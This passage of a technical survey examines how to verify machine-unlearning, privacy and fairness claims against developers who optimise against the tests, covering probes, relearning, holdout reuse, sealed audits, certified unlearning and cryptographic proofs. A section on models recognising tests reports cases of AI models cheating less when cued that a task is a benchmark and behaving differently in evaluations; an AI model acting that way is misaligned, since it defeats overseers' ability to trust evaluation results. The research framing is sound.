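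| TOFU, leakage over 64 sampled answers | 84.3 | 75.9 | 73.7 |
| TOFU, correct answers after relearning | | 20.4 | 20.4 |
| MUSE, word-for-word recall | 56.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| MUSE, word-for-word recall after relearning | | 41.5 | 26.8 |
| MUSE, knowledge | 63.7 | 41.3 | 40.1 |
| MUSE, knowledge after relearning | | 50.1 | 45.3 |
| MUSE, leakage over 64 sampled answers | 96.4 | 90.9 | 80.6 |

The training objective did not include any of these tests in this form, so the gains on MUSE are evidence that lowering the probes' success removed some knowledge. But the remaining leakage is large. On TOFU, relearning erased all of the advantage over NPO, and sampling 64 answers erased most of it. The probes cannot reliably measure how much knowledge is left at the targeted layers, because the model was trained to defeat that type of probe.

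The PARS model's membership inference score on TOFU should also worry a verifier. It was −104.6, compared with −1.8 for the original model and between −3.1 and −6.3 for the other unlearned models. Reisizadeh and colleagues read this as much weaker memorisation, but it may instead be the kind of overshoot that Hayes and colleagues observed.

### How fast a model relearns

In a relearning test, the tester trains the whole model on a few forgotten examples, so there is no need to choose a layer or a type of probe. The tester then measures either how long the model takes to regain a set level of accuracy or how well it does after a fixed number of steps. The index used for DECAF takes the first approach, dividing the unlearned model's relearning time by the retrained model's.

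Yong and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models on five images of the forgotten class and counted the epochs, or passes through those images, until each model recognised 90% of new images of that class.

| Model | Runs that reached 90% | Epochs needed | Accuracy on other classes by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
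| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | | |

Retrained models also learned the forgotten class, since five images are enough to teach a class to a network that already has good features. Models treated with SSD or POUR-D learned it faster and with less damage to the other classes, which is fairly convincing evidence that they had kept some information about it. The POUR-D models took about a third as long as the retrained models, although POUR-D is designed to erase representations.

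SCRUB's result is harder to interpret because, after four or five epochs, the model was apparently assigning every image to the forgotten class. Such a model classifies every image in that class correctly and every other image incorrectly. SCRUB would have looked like the worst method if judged only by how quickly it recovered the forgotten class. A tester also has to record accuracy on the other classes, and preferably stop the run when that accuracy collapses.

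Amnesiac unlearning passed the relearning test but failed all six representation tests. If its models relearned as reliably as retrained ones, three failures to relearn in a row would happen about 3% of the time, so they may even be harder to restore than models that never saw the class. Both results are consistent with the method thoroughly scrambling the model's representation of the class. A verifier would accept that if the goal is to prevent recovery, but not if the model must be equivalent to a retrained one.

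The verdict also depends on how many epochs the tester allows for training. With a limit of 10, only SCRUB would fail. With 20, POUR-D would fail in two runs out of three and SSD would pass. With 40, SSD would fail every time and the retrained models would still pass, but with 50, most retrained models would fail too. So the test is most informative within a certain range of limits, which the tester can find only by running the same procedure on retrained models. The learning rate and the choice of the five images presumably matter in the same way.

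The language-model results show what can go wrong without that comparison. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained each unlearned MUSE model for 75 steps on a small part of the forget set. Models unlearned with GradDiff and SimNPO then scored 73.2 and 78.9 on word-for-word recall of the forget set, while the original model scored 56.3. The 75 steps evidently made these two models memorize more of the text than the original had, and some of the recall in the other models may be new as well. Running the same steps on a retrained model would have shown how much of the recall was new.

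Developers can train against relearning too. One method, SAM, extends NPO by searching for small weight changes that would undo the unlearning and training the model to withstand them. In Reisizadeh and colleagues' test, this made almost no difference to real relearning. Afterward, SAM scored 41.3 on recall and 50.1 on knowledge, against 41.5 and 50.1 for plain NPO. The result suggests that relearning is hard to defeat by training against an approximation of it, but it is one comparison on one benchmark, by researchers with a rival method, and SAM did better than NPO when the tester sampled 64 answers. A developer who simulated the tester's exact procedure, with the same examples and number of steps, might do better, though the tester could respond with other examples and more steps.

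### Altered inputs and amplified shortcuts

A tester can also change the input instead of the weights. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) altered forgotten images too slightly for a person to notice, then looked for versions that the unlearned model recognised but a retrained model did not. They call this residual knowledge and found it for over 7% of forgotten CIFAR-10 images.

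Hsu and colleagues prove, under some assumptions about the data, that when inputs have many dimensions, two slightly different models will disagree near a great many of them. Two retrained models would therefore disagree as well, and a verifier should subtract their rate of disagreement before treating any of the 7% as a leak. Their remedy, RURK, searches for such altered images during training and penalises the model for recognising them. It lowers residual knowledge, as expected, since it trains on that statistic. A model could achieve this by becoming less stable around the forgotten images, so a verifier should also check the result with a different kind of test, such as a probe or relearning.

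Some restoration tests can show whether a model can use the information that a probe finds. The *Association Restoration Test* of Lu and Ji (2026) checks this for shortcuts. In one dataset, most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds on water, so a classifier can learn to judge the bird by its background. For each type of bird, the test finds the direction in the last representation that separates the two backgrounds. It then amplifies each image's existing component along that direction and passes the result to the model's last layer. If errors that follow the background return, the last layer can still use the shortcut.

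Lu and Ji adapted four unlearning methods, including SalUn and SCRUB, to make the background harder to predict from the representations within each type of bird. This is close to training against a probe, yet a refitted probe still identified the background 84.6% of the time on average across these four methods and three others meant to reduce reliance on shortcuts, compared with 85.0% in the ordinary model. The probe's scores varied too little to separate good methods from bad ones, although accuracy on the worst-performing group of images ranged from 20.6% to 81.3%.

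The restoration test did distinguish them. Amplification had little effect on a model retrained on balanced data but often brought the shortcut back in models adapted with the other four methods. On a second dataset, where the shortcut links hair colour to gender, three of those four methods had matched the balanced model's worst-group accuracy of about 81% before amplification. Output accuracy therefore could not have shown which models had dropped the shortcut.

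The test covers one direction per class in one layer, and its result depends on how strongly the tester amplifies that direction. Lu and Ji did not train a model against it. A developer could pass by changing only the last layer so that it ignores that direction. That may be a good fix if the claim is only about the model's present decisions. But the background would remain in the representation, and later retraining the last layer on similar photographs could teach the model to use it again.

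## Does it help to keep tests secret, refresh them or combine them?

Several of the tests that have held up best so far have never been tried on a developer who trained against them. A verifier could try to make it harder to train against a test by keeping it secret, drawing new records for each use, or combining it with other tests. How much this helps depends on what the developer can learn from the results and whether the statistic measures the whole property being verified.

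### How scores leak a hidden test set

A sealed test set contains records that the developer can neither see nor choose, and the verifier releases only limited results from it. The developer still learns a little about the hidden records from each released score. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies how this information accumulates in competitions on Kaggle, a website where participants predict hidden labels and see their scores on a public ranking.

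Suppose 4,000 records have hidden yes-or-no labels, and a participant submits random guesses. About half of the submissions score slightly above 50% by luck. The participant keeps these and takes a majority vote on each record. By a rough calculation, the vote scores 61% after 1,000 submissions, although it would still score about 50% on any other records.

If the participant had fixed all 1,000 submissions in advance, there would be a 95% probability that every score was within 3.6 percentage points of the true accuracy. The 11-point error arises because the final submission depends on the earlier scores. With k submissions and n records, such error grows in proportion to √(k/n), whereas the error for a fixed list grows only in proportion to √(log k / n).

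An honest analyst can make the same mistake. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-back records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. The analyst kept only the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then built a classifier from the 500 strongest. It scored over 63% on the held-back records, although no classifier could be expected to beat 50% on new records. A developer who adjusts an unlearning method until the verifier's score improves is in much the same position.

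Dwork and colleagues' remedy is a reusable test set, Thresholdout, which limits what each answer reveals:

1. The developer asks about some quantity, such as a classifier's accuracy.
2. The verifier computes it on the training data and on the hidden data, and compares the difference with a threshold that includes some random noise.
3. If the difference is below the threshold, the verifier returns the training figure. The developer learns only that this figure is about right.
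4. If the difference is above the threshold, the verifier returns the hidden figure with noise added and deducts one from a budget. Once the budget runs out, it stops answering.

In the simulation, this prevented almost all overfitting to the hidden data, and the reported accuracy was off by at most about four percentage points. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of hidden records, provided that few of them draw on the budget. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), an earlier paper by the same group, reports that for questions in general, any computationally efficient method needs an amount of data that grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions. Thresholdout can answer more because most of its answers only confirm a figure the developer already had.

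A verifier who releases only "pass" or "fail" reveals even less. Dwork and colleagues bound the chance of passing by luck by counting the feedback histories a developer could have seen. With b bits of feedback, there are at most 2^b histories, so the feedback can multiply that chance by at most 2^b. Ten pass-or-fail answers allow 1,024 histories, which raises a one-in-a-million chance to at most about one in a thousand. A score on 4,000 records can take 4,001 values, so ten scores allow about 10^36 histories and the bound becomes useless.

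Suppose the verifier also stops at the first pass. A developer that is still submitting has seen only failures, so it could have planned all its submissions in advance. The chance that any of them passes by luck is at most the sum of their separate chances. The verifier can therefore keep that chance at or below 5% over ten attempts by limiting each attempt's chance of a lucky pass to 0.5%.

Blum and Hardt's mechanism, the Ladder, is for cases where participants need scores. It publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a margin of 0.01, a score between 0 and 1 can improve at most 100 times, so most submissions reveal very little. The error is at most in proportion to

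(log(kn) / n)^(1/3),

which barely grows with the number of submissions. When Blum and Hardt tried the majority-vote attack on 4,000 labels, the Ladder's error stayed within what chance alone would produce, while the ordinary ranking became badly biased. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle had. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so reusing a test set is not always harmful in practice.

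The Ladder's guarantee for each participant assumes that nobody uses more than one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Testing a developer who could submit through ten subsidiaries would therefore require about ten times as much data.

Tests of unlearning are harder to keep secret or refresh, because the developer has to know the forget set to remove it. The verifier can hide the wording of its questions and the unseen records it uses for comparison, but it cannot hide or replace the forgotten records.

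### The sealed-audit theorem

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, prove a limit on how far a sealed test can overstate progress. Let E(θ) be the true average loss, or prediction error, of a model with weights θ. At each training step, the model receives credit for the reduction in loss:

credit at step t = E(θ_(t−1)) − E(θ_t).

The credit is negative if the model gets worse. When the credits are added up, every intermediate loss appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the endpoints remain:

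total credit = E(θ_0) − E(θ_T).

The total therefore equals the true improvement, whatever happened in between. In practice, the verifier estimates the loss from a panel of n records. Let Δ be the largest sampling error, meaning the largest gap between panel loss and true loss, for any model the developer could reach. The first model can look at most Δ worse than it is, and the last at most Δ better, so

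apparent improvement ≤ true improvement + 2Δ.

The number of steps does not matter. Mittal and Gupta also checked this argument with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. If the developer can reach N models and losses lie between 0 and R, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

2Δ ≤ 2R × √(log(2N/δ) / (2n)).

Take R = 1, N = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and n = 10,000. The logarithm of 40,000 is 10.6, and dividing by 20,000 gives 0.00053. The square root is 0.023, which doubles to 0.046. If a model appears to have improved by 0.10, the verifier can be 95% confident that it has truly improved by at least 0.054. The limit rises slowly with N, but N can be enormous:

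| Models the developer could reach | Largest possible excess, 10,000 records |
|---|---|
| 2 (the first and last, both fixed before any results) | 0.030 |
| 1,000 | 0.046 |
| 1 million | 0.059 |
| Every setting of a network with 1 million 16-bit weights | 47 |

An excess of 47 is meaningless because the loss cannot exceed 1. The verifier would need about ten billion records to bring it back to 0.046. Mittal and Gupta acknowledge that their bound is not useful for a network that can memorise the panel, and today's large models have far more than a million weights.

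The verifier can still get a useful bound by restricting feedback. A developer who knows nothing about the panel except ten pass-or-fail answers can arrive at no more than 1,024 final models, one for each possible sequence of answers. This gives a bound of about 0.046, regardless of the network's size. The bound fails if the developer learns about the panel in any other way.

Mittal and Gupta's experiments used grid puzzles and a loss capped at about 4.6. In one experiment, an attacker proposed 8,000 changes to a model and saw the model's exact score on a 200-record panel each time. The table shows how much larger the improvement on the panel was than the improvement on fresh records, averaged over 20 runs. The calculated limit on this gap was 1.64.

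| What the verifier released | Excess |
|---|---|
| Exact scores on the same panel | 3.24 |
| Scores on a new random part of the panel each time | 1.37 |
| Scores through the Ladder | 0.00 |
| Rounded scores | 0.00 |
| One score at the end | 0.00 |

The excess of 3.24 is consistent with the theorem, because the limit of 1.64 applies to 8,000 models fixed in advance, and an attacker who responds to scores can reach many more. Refreshing the sample from the same panel kept the excess only slightly below the limit, so it was a far weaker defence than releasing less information. A larger panel also helped. The attacker exceeded the limit in every run with up to 800 records and in none with 3,200 or more.

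If a developer can train on a secret test, the apparent improvement can be entirely false. When Mittal and Gupta trained a model directly on a panel of 24 records, it appeared to improve by 2.39, while its true performance fell by 1.50. A verifier who tracks a developer's progress should also subtract losses rather than only credit gains, because a model that alternated between better and worse states was credited with 1.42 even though it ended slightly worse than it began.

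All these remedies stop a developer from fitting the sample, but none fixes a statistic that measures only part of the property. Mittal and Gupta state that their theorem does not certify that the audit covers everything a user of the model cares about. The AI tutor that learned to repeat one activity scored higher even on learners it had never trained on, so keeping the test cases secret would have made no difference.

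### Secret methods and secret samples

Secrecy can protect the choice of statistic as well as the data, since a developer cannot deliberately train against a test it does not know about. If the verifier picks one of ten tests at random after the model is finished, a violator who targeted one of them has a one-in-ten chance of facing it. With the pass rates assumed earlier for violators (90% on a targeted test and 5% on any other), the likelihood ratio of a pass is 7, compared with 1.06 if the violator had known which test to expect. But if the developer knows all ten tests and can train against them together, choosing at random does not help.

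A hidden threshold is less useful. A developer who pushes the statistic as low as possible will probably pass wherever the threshold lies. A developer who is allowed to resubmit can also find the threshold by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, and ten pass-or-fail results narrow that range to about a thousandth of its original width. Hiding the threshold also prevents honest developers from knowing what standard they have to meet.

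The argument about secrecy has a long history in computer security. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace it to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher system should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. Claude Shannon later put the same idea as "The enemy knows the system being used". Hall and colleagues concede that hiding a design can help, because an attacker first has to work it out. They object to relying on secrecy as the main protection, which can create a false sense of security.

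Secrecy also keeps outsiders from finding flaws in a test. Researchers were able to rerun the TOFU benchmark with different wordings of the right answers, and they discovered that its forget quality score depends on the wording. If the test had been secret, only the verifier could have noticed. But making a test public doesn't guarantee that anyone will look for flaws. Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's point that open code improves security only if people study it and developers fix the bugs promptly.

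A sensible compromise is to publish the method and keep the sample secret, much as cryptographers publish a cipher and hide only the key. If a sample leaks, the verifier can often draw another, but replacing a leaked method may take years of research. The retained records that RUV uses as hidden controls suit this arrangement well. For blind spots in a published test, verifiers could borrow another custom that Hall and colleagues describe, in which researchers report a flaw privately and publish it after allowing time for a fix.

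### When a second test adds something

Adding a statistic helps only if it catches violators that the others miss. Suppose each of two tests passes 95% of honest models and 30% of violators, even after targeting. Either test alone has a likelihood ratio of 3.2. The value of passing both depends on which violators get through:

| Violators that pass the second test | Violators that pass both | Honest models that pass both | Likelihood ratio |
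|---|---|---|---|
| The same ones that pass the first | 30% | 95% | 3.2 |
| A random 30% | 9% | 90% | 10 |
| Only ones that fail the first | 0% | 90% | Unlimited |

In the top row, the honest failures also coincide, so the second test effectively duplicates the first. Two distances computed from the same network's representations can come close to this. By contrast, KL and Wasserstein tests caught different manipulated samples in Lafargue and colleagues' fairness audit. A verifier has to measure the overlap on violators that targeted both tests, because tests that disagree about ordinary models may still miss the same violations, and training can find these.

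### A second source of data

Combining statistics doesn't help if they all rely on data from a source the developer controls. For example, a platform might give the auditor a fair model through a special audit interface while serving a discriminatory one to its users. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that an auditor who sees only the answers from the audit interface cannot detect this swap if those answers satisfy the fairness test. More queries wouldn't help, because the fair model would answer those too.

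They propose comparing the audit interface with an independent source, such as what ordinary users see. The two sources may record different things. A hiring tool's audit interface might have a field for gender, for instance, while its public application form has only a name. The auditor then has to guess the match, and some mismatches will occur even if the platform is honest. If the matching is right with probability p and the platform has changed a share γ of the checked answers, then

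P(mismatch) = γp + (1 − γ)(1 − p).

An honest platform has γ = 0. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues guessed gender from French first names with an accuracy of p = 0.942. At that accuracy, 127 checks of an honest platform would produce about seven mismatches. The auditor flags the platform if there are more mismatches than chance would explain.

They tested this on a simulated platform whose model gave women favourable predictions at 24% of the men's rate. On the audit interface, the platform changed some of the women's unfavourable predictions to favourable ones. Changing 32% of them was enough to reach the required 80% and pass the fairness test, but it also increased the number of mismatches. The auditor detected the manipulation 70% of the time when it used 127 of its 750 queries for cross-checks, and essentially every time when it used about 340. This left fewer queries for measuring fairness,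 so the fairness estimate became less precise.

If the platform had changed 32% of all the checked answers, the formula would give about 43 mismatches in 127 checks, and the auditor would almost never miss that. The detection rate may have been lower because only women with unfavourable predictions were affected. An auditor should base the number of checks on the share of all answers that a violation would change, which can be much smaller than the share within one group.

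The two tests work well together because they miss different things. A platform that discriminates openly passes the consistency test but fails the fairness test, while one that hides its discrimination does the reverse. The platform must not supply the estimate of matching accuracy, because it could then claim that matching is poor enough to explain every mismatch, and the consistency test would not work at any sample size. The platform must also be unable to recognise the auditor among its users.

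### Models that recognise tests

A model may suspect that it is being tested even when the test is kept secret from its developer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, its results may not predict its behaviour in ordinary use, even if the verifier keeps the questions secret.

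Models that suspect they are being tested do not always behave differently. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct. This suggests that a verifier should worry more about a test whose purpose is obvious than about one that looks artificial.

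A newer model may be more sensitive to signs that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment, which the author calls very tentative, using a task designed to tempt Anthropic's models to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour lowered Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but lowered the previous version's only from 57% to 53%. If a verifier ran the task ten times and passed a model that never cheated, Fable 5.2 would pass about 48% of the time with that line and less than 2% without it.

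Awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic figures reported in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). That percentage does not measure whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, and cheema argues that Anthropic should measure the direction and size of the effect. The goal is evaluation invariance, meaning that a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested.

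A verifier can test for invariance by running the same task with and without an explicit cue that it is a test. A clear difference in results refutes invariance, but similar results are weak evidence for it if the model treats the task as a test even without the cue. Comparing test results with records of real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, avoids that problem as long as the developer has not chosen which records the verifier sees.

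## Which guarantees hold whatever the developer optimises?

Some procedures for making a model limit a risk whatever objective the developer trains on, so adding a verification statistic to the objective does not weaken the limit. Differential privacy is the main guarantee of this type for training data. LEACE's guarantee against linear probes and the certificates for fair representations hold for a similar reason. To verify that a developer followed such a procedure, checking the procedure itself gives much better evidence than measuring the finished model, which could also have come from a different procedure.

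### Differential privacy as a limit on every attack

Differential privacy restricts how much one record can change the probabilities of the models that training might produce. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

for every set S of possible models and every two datasets D and D′ that differ in a single record. Smaller values of ε and δ mean more privacy, and δ is usually tiny.

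The limit on membership inference follows in one step. Whatever an attack computes, there is some set of models for which its answer is "member". Call that set S, and let D contain the record in question while D′ lacks it. The probability on the left is then the attack's true positive rate and the one on the right is its false positive rate, so

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ.

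Applying the same argument to the models for which the answer is "non-member" gives a second limit:

true positive rate ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − δ − false positive rate).

Both hold even if the attacker knows the weights, the training code and every other record. The table gives the resulting limits when δ is close to zero.

| ε | Highest true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% | Highest accuracy with equal numbers of members and non-members |
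|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 88.1% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 98.2% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

At ε = 8, the first limit is 298%, which rules out nothing, and the second still allows an almost perfect attack. Aerni and colleagues found that models trained with such weak noise leaked little, but they measured this with particular attacks, and a better attack could overturn the result.

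Developers usually obtain the guarantee with DP-SGD, a noisy version of ordinary training. In each round, the developer draws a random batch, computes the change each record would make to the weights, and shortens any change that exceeds a set length. It then sums the changes, adds random noise and updates the model. The length limit caps what one record can contribute, and the noise hides a contribution of that size. The guarantee still holds if the developer adds a penalty to the objective, as long as it can compute the penalty separately for each record. A penalty such as HSIC compares the records in a batch with one another, so one record can alter the changes computed for the others, and the standard guarantee no longer applies.

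Choosing among several trained models also weakens the privacy guarantee. If a developer trains ten models with ε = 1 each and releases the one that does best on public test data, the simplest rule for combining guarantees gives ε = 10. More careful rules give a lower ε, but a verifier still needs to know about the nine discarded models.

The guarantee also covers only the exact procedure analysed. The usual analysis of DP-SGD covers only the noisy sum, but real implementations then divide that sum by the actual or expected batch size, which can depend on whether a given record is present. Dividing by 1,001 instead of 1,000 makes the noise in every weight 0.1% smaller. An attacker who knows everything else couldn't detect this from one weight, but could use ten million weights to estimate the noise level to within about 0.02%. In *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, Wang, Cui and colleagues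 (2026) found settings in which an attack could identify half of the members with a false positive rate below 20%, where the usual analysis implied a rate above 40%. They also measured leakage above the claimed limit in four published implementations, three of which used Meta's Opacus library. They tested single rounds on small datasets, so it is unclear how much this matters over a full training run.

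### Certified unlearning

Differential privacy protects every record in advance, and it weakens quickly for groups. The ε for 20 records together can be 20 times the ε for one, so it gives almost no protection to a forget set of several hundred. Certified unlearning instead allows the original model to depend heavily on the forget set, and makes a promise only about the model after deletion. If U is the unlearned model and R is the retrained one, both of them random, then for every set S of models

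P(U ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(R ∈ S) + δ,

and the same holds with U and R exchanged. Any test that tries to tell unlearned models from retrained ones therefore faces the limits in the table above, whether it uses outputs, probes or relearning. The reference doesn't have to be ordinary retraining. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) compares the result with that of any algorithm that has no access to the forget set.

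Full retraining meets the definition with ε and δ at zero. A developer who plans ahead can reduce the computation this takes. Xue and colleagues describe a scheme called SISA, which splits the data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and combines their predictions. With 20 parts, deleting one record means retraining on about 5% of the data. Twenty deletions scattered at random would affect about 64% of the parts, so SISA saves less computation as requests accumulate.

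Most certified methods that avoid retraining assume a convex loss, which has a single valley for training to descend into. Neural networks have many valleys, and a small early difference can send training into another one. Mu and Klabjan (2024), in *Rewind-to-Delete*, offer a method for this nonconvex case:

1. The developer trains for T steps on all the data, saves the weights from K steps before the end, and adds random noise to the final weights before using them.
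2. After a deletion request, the developer goes back to the saved weights and runs K steps on the retained set only.
3. The developer adds fresh noise to the result.

The saved weights still reflect the forget set, and the noise has to hide what remains of that influence. The proof assumes that every step uses the whole dataset, that no record's gradient is longer than G, and that no gradient changes more than L times as fast as the weights. With step size η and m forgotten records out of n, the required standard deviation of the noise is

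σ = 2mG × h(K) × √(2 log(1.25/δ)) / (Lnε),

where

h(K) = ((1 + ηLn/(n − m))^(T−K) − 1) × (1 + ηL)^K.

The first factor of h limits how far apart training with and without the forget set could have drifted when the weights were saved. The second factor accounts for how much that gap could grow over the next K steps, even though both runs then use the same data.

To see what this can require, suppose G and L are both 1, the step size is 0.001, training takes 5,000 steps, and the forget set is 1% of the data. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the formula gives:

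| Share of training repeated | Noise needed in each weight |
|---|---|
| None | 15.0 |
| 50% | 13.5 |
| 90% | 5.7 |
| 99% | 0.71 |
| 100% | 0 |

Repeating half of the training reduces the noise by only a tenth. Skipping even one of the 5,000 steps would require noise of 0.014, more than the 0.01 that Mu and Klabjan used in their main comparison of methods. The result is very sensitive to these invented constants because h grows exponentially with ηLT. Shorter training with smaller steps would need far less noise. Mu and Klabjan left one rival method out of their experiments because its creators had said that an exponential made its bound too loose for practical use.

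Their largest test used an image classifier with 11.2 million parameters, trained on photographs of 100 celebrities. Repeating 19% of the training took 0.91 hours, compared with 4.57 hours for the original run. The theorem doesn't strictly cover the models they tested, because they trained on batches instead of the whole dataset and estimated G and L from samples, where the largest value may be well below the true maximum.

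### What the weights cannot prove

A guarantee about a procedure is useful only if the developer followed the procedure. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that no one can confirm this from the finished model. Each training step moves the weights by the average of the changes computed from the records in a batch, and different batches can have the same average. For example, changes of 2 and 4 average 3, as do changes of 1 and 5. Two different datasets can therefore produce exactly the same weights.

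In the simplest case, two customers supply identical records. When one asks for deletion, the current weights could equally have come from a training run that used only the other customer's copy. If unlearning means having weights that could have come from the retained set, the developer has already unlearned the record without doing anything. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is a property of the algorithm, and that an auditor can check only whether the developer ran a particular algorithm designed for outside scrutiny. They accept that certified unlearning gives rigorous guarantees, but someone still has to check that the developer ran the certified method.

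The argument defeats definitions that depend on which weights are possible, but it weakens evidence much less, because evidence depends on which weights are probable. Retraining without a customer's letter could in principle produce a model that recites the letter. But if no copy remained in the data, this would be so unlikely that a verifier who saw the model recite it could safely reject the developer's claim to have unlearned it. A verifier can use the weights to refute a claim of unlearning in this way, but not to confirm one.

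The same holds for differential privacy. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) shows that black-box auditing cannot verify any such guarantee. A procedure that ignores its data and always returns the same weights is perfectly private, but ordinary training could produce those weights too. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can detect certain planted behaviours.

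One response is to define unlearning by a property that can be checked from a model's outputs. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) argues that comparison with a retrained model only moves the problem, since somebody then has to verify the retrained model. It proposes that a model's outputs should have nearly the same distribution whether its inputs come from the retained data alone or from a mixture that includes the forgotten data. An auditor can estimate this, but it is not the same as matching a retrained model. A model retrained without any pictures of trucks might fail the test because its outputs on trucks could differ from its outputs on everything else, while a model that still represents the forgotten records internally might pass. The developer can also train on the criterion directly, which brings back the problems of estimating a distance from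 samples.

### How easily can a developer forge a training log?

A developer could document its training with a log of the weights at many points and the batches used in between. The verifier then recomputes some of the steps. Rounding varies slightly with the hardware and the order of operations, so the verifier has to tolerate small errors. Thudi and colleagues argued that a dishonest developer could exploit this tolerance by submitting a log that omits the deleted records, even though the model had trained on them.

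Baluta and colleagues disputed the danger of forgery in 2023. They argued that recomputation with the same hardware, software and random seeds should produce no error, so a verifier should accept none. They proved that existing forgery methods cannot meet that standard.

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, considered a zero-error rule unrealistic when the original hardware is unavailable, and measured the errors from both honest recomputation and forgery. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on the same type of GPU, honest recomputation was off by at most about 10^−6. Forgeries that replaced every record in a batch had errors at least 10,000 times as large as honest ones. In bfloat16, a coarser number format, the factor was still about 100. Forgeries that replaced a single record had errors ranging from about the same size as honest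 ones to nearly 100,000 times as large.

Deletion requests often concern only a few records per batch, so the single-record case matters most to a verifier, but it is also the least reassuring. Training normally uses each record many times, which helps the verifier because a forger has to get every one of those steps right. Suliman and colleagues found that the errors varied widely during training. They conjecture, but do not prove, that exact forgery is computationally infeasible even for simple models. The networks they tested had at most 5.7 million parameters.

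Setting the tolerance is also difficult. A verifier that recomputes steps on its own GPU might see errors of 10^−8 and set that as the limit, but an honest log from another type of GPU can differ by 10^−6 and would fail. Dishonest providers have also passed some record-based checks of unlearning, as Binchi Zhang and colleagues showed in 2024.

### Cryptographic proofs of training

Cryptography can replace the log with a proof. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the data and weights without revealing them. It then gives the verifier a zero-knowledge proof that a stated computation links them, which also keeps them secret. The proof uses exact whole-number arithmetic, so the verifier does not have to allow for rounding errors. The verifier does not have to trust the developer or its hardware.

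The main obstacle is the amount of computation needed to produce the proof. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects reported computing requirements for many systems, including VeriDP and VeriLoRA. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for its own system and two older ones, Kaizen and Confidential-DPproof. *zkDL* (2023) was an early system for proving training steps, and *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapted such proofs to unlearning. The hardware differs from row to row, so the table gives only a rough idea of scale.

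| System | What it proves | Largest test | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkUnlearner | A retraining step left out the chosen data | Tiny network with 4 inputs, 4 hidden units and 4 outputs | 0.94 seconds per step |
| zkDL | A training step was correct | 10 million parameters | Under 1 second per step |
| Kaizen | A training step was correct | VGG-11, an image classifier | About 15 minutes per step |
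| Confidential-DPproof | The developer ran DP-SGD | CIFAR-10 images | About 100 hours |
| VeriDP | Each DP-SGD step limited every record's contribution and added the noise | 11.2 million parameters | 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per record |
| VeriLoRA | A fine-tuning step was correct | 13 billion parameters | 2 to 4 minutes per step |
| zkLLMPoT | A fixed model has a stated loss on the auditor's text | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the main operations on 512 tokens |

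VeriLoRA covers a low-compute form of fine-tuning that changes only a small add-on to the model, and proving each training step still takes about a thousand times as long as running it. Proving 10,000 steps would take between two weeks and a month on one GPU. If the same factor applied to a training run that cost $100 million, the proof would cost $100 billion. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* describes a differentially private method for convex problems. Verifying its guarantee takes less compute than running the fastest known training algorithm, but no comparable result covers neural networks.

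Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove training by proving a test result instead. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses the test text, and the developer proves the model's loss on it. Because the weights are fixed first, the developer cannot fit them to the test text, and the proof prevents it from misreporting the loss. But the loss is still a verification statistic, and even a correctly reported loss can miss part of the property being verified.

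### What a valid proof leaves open

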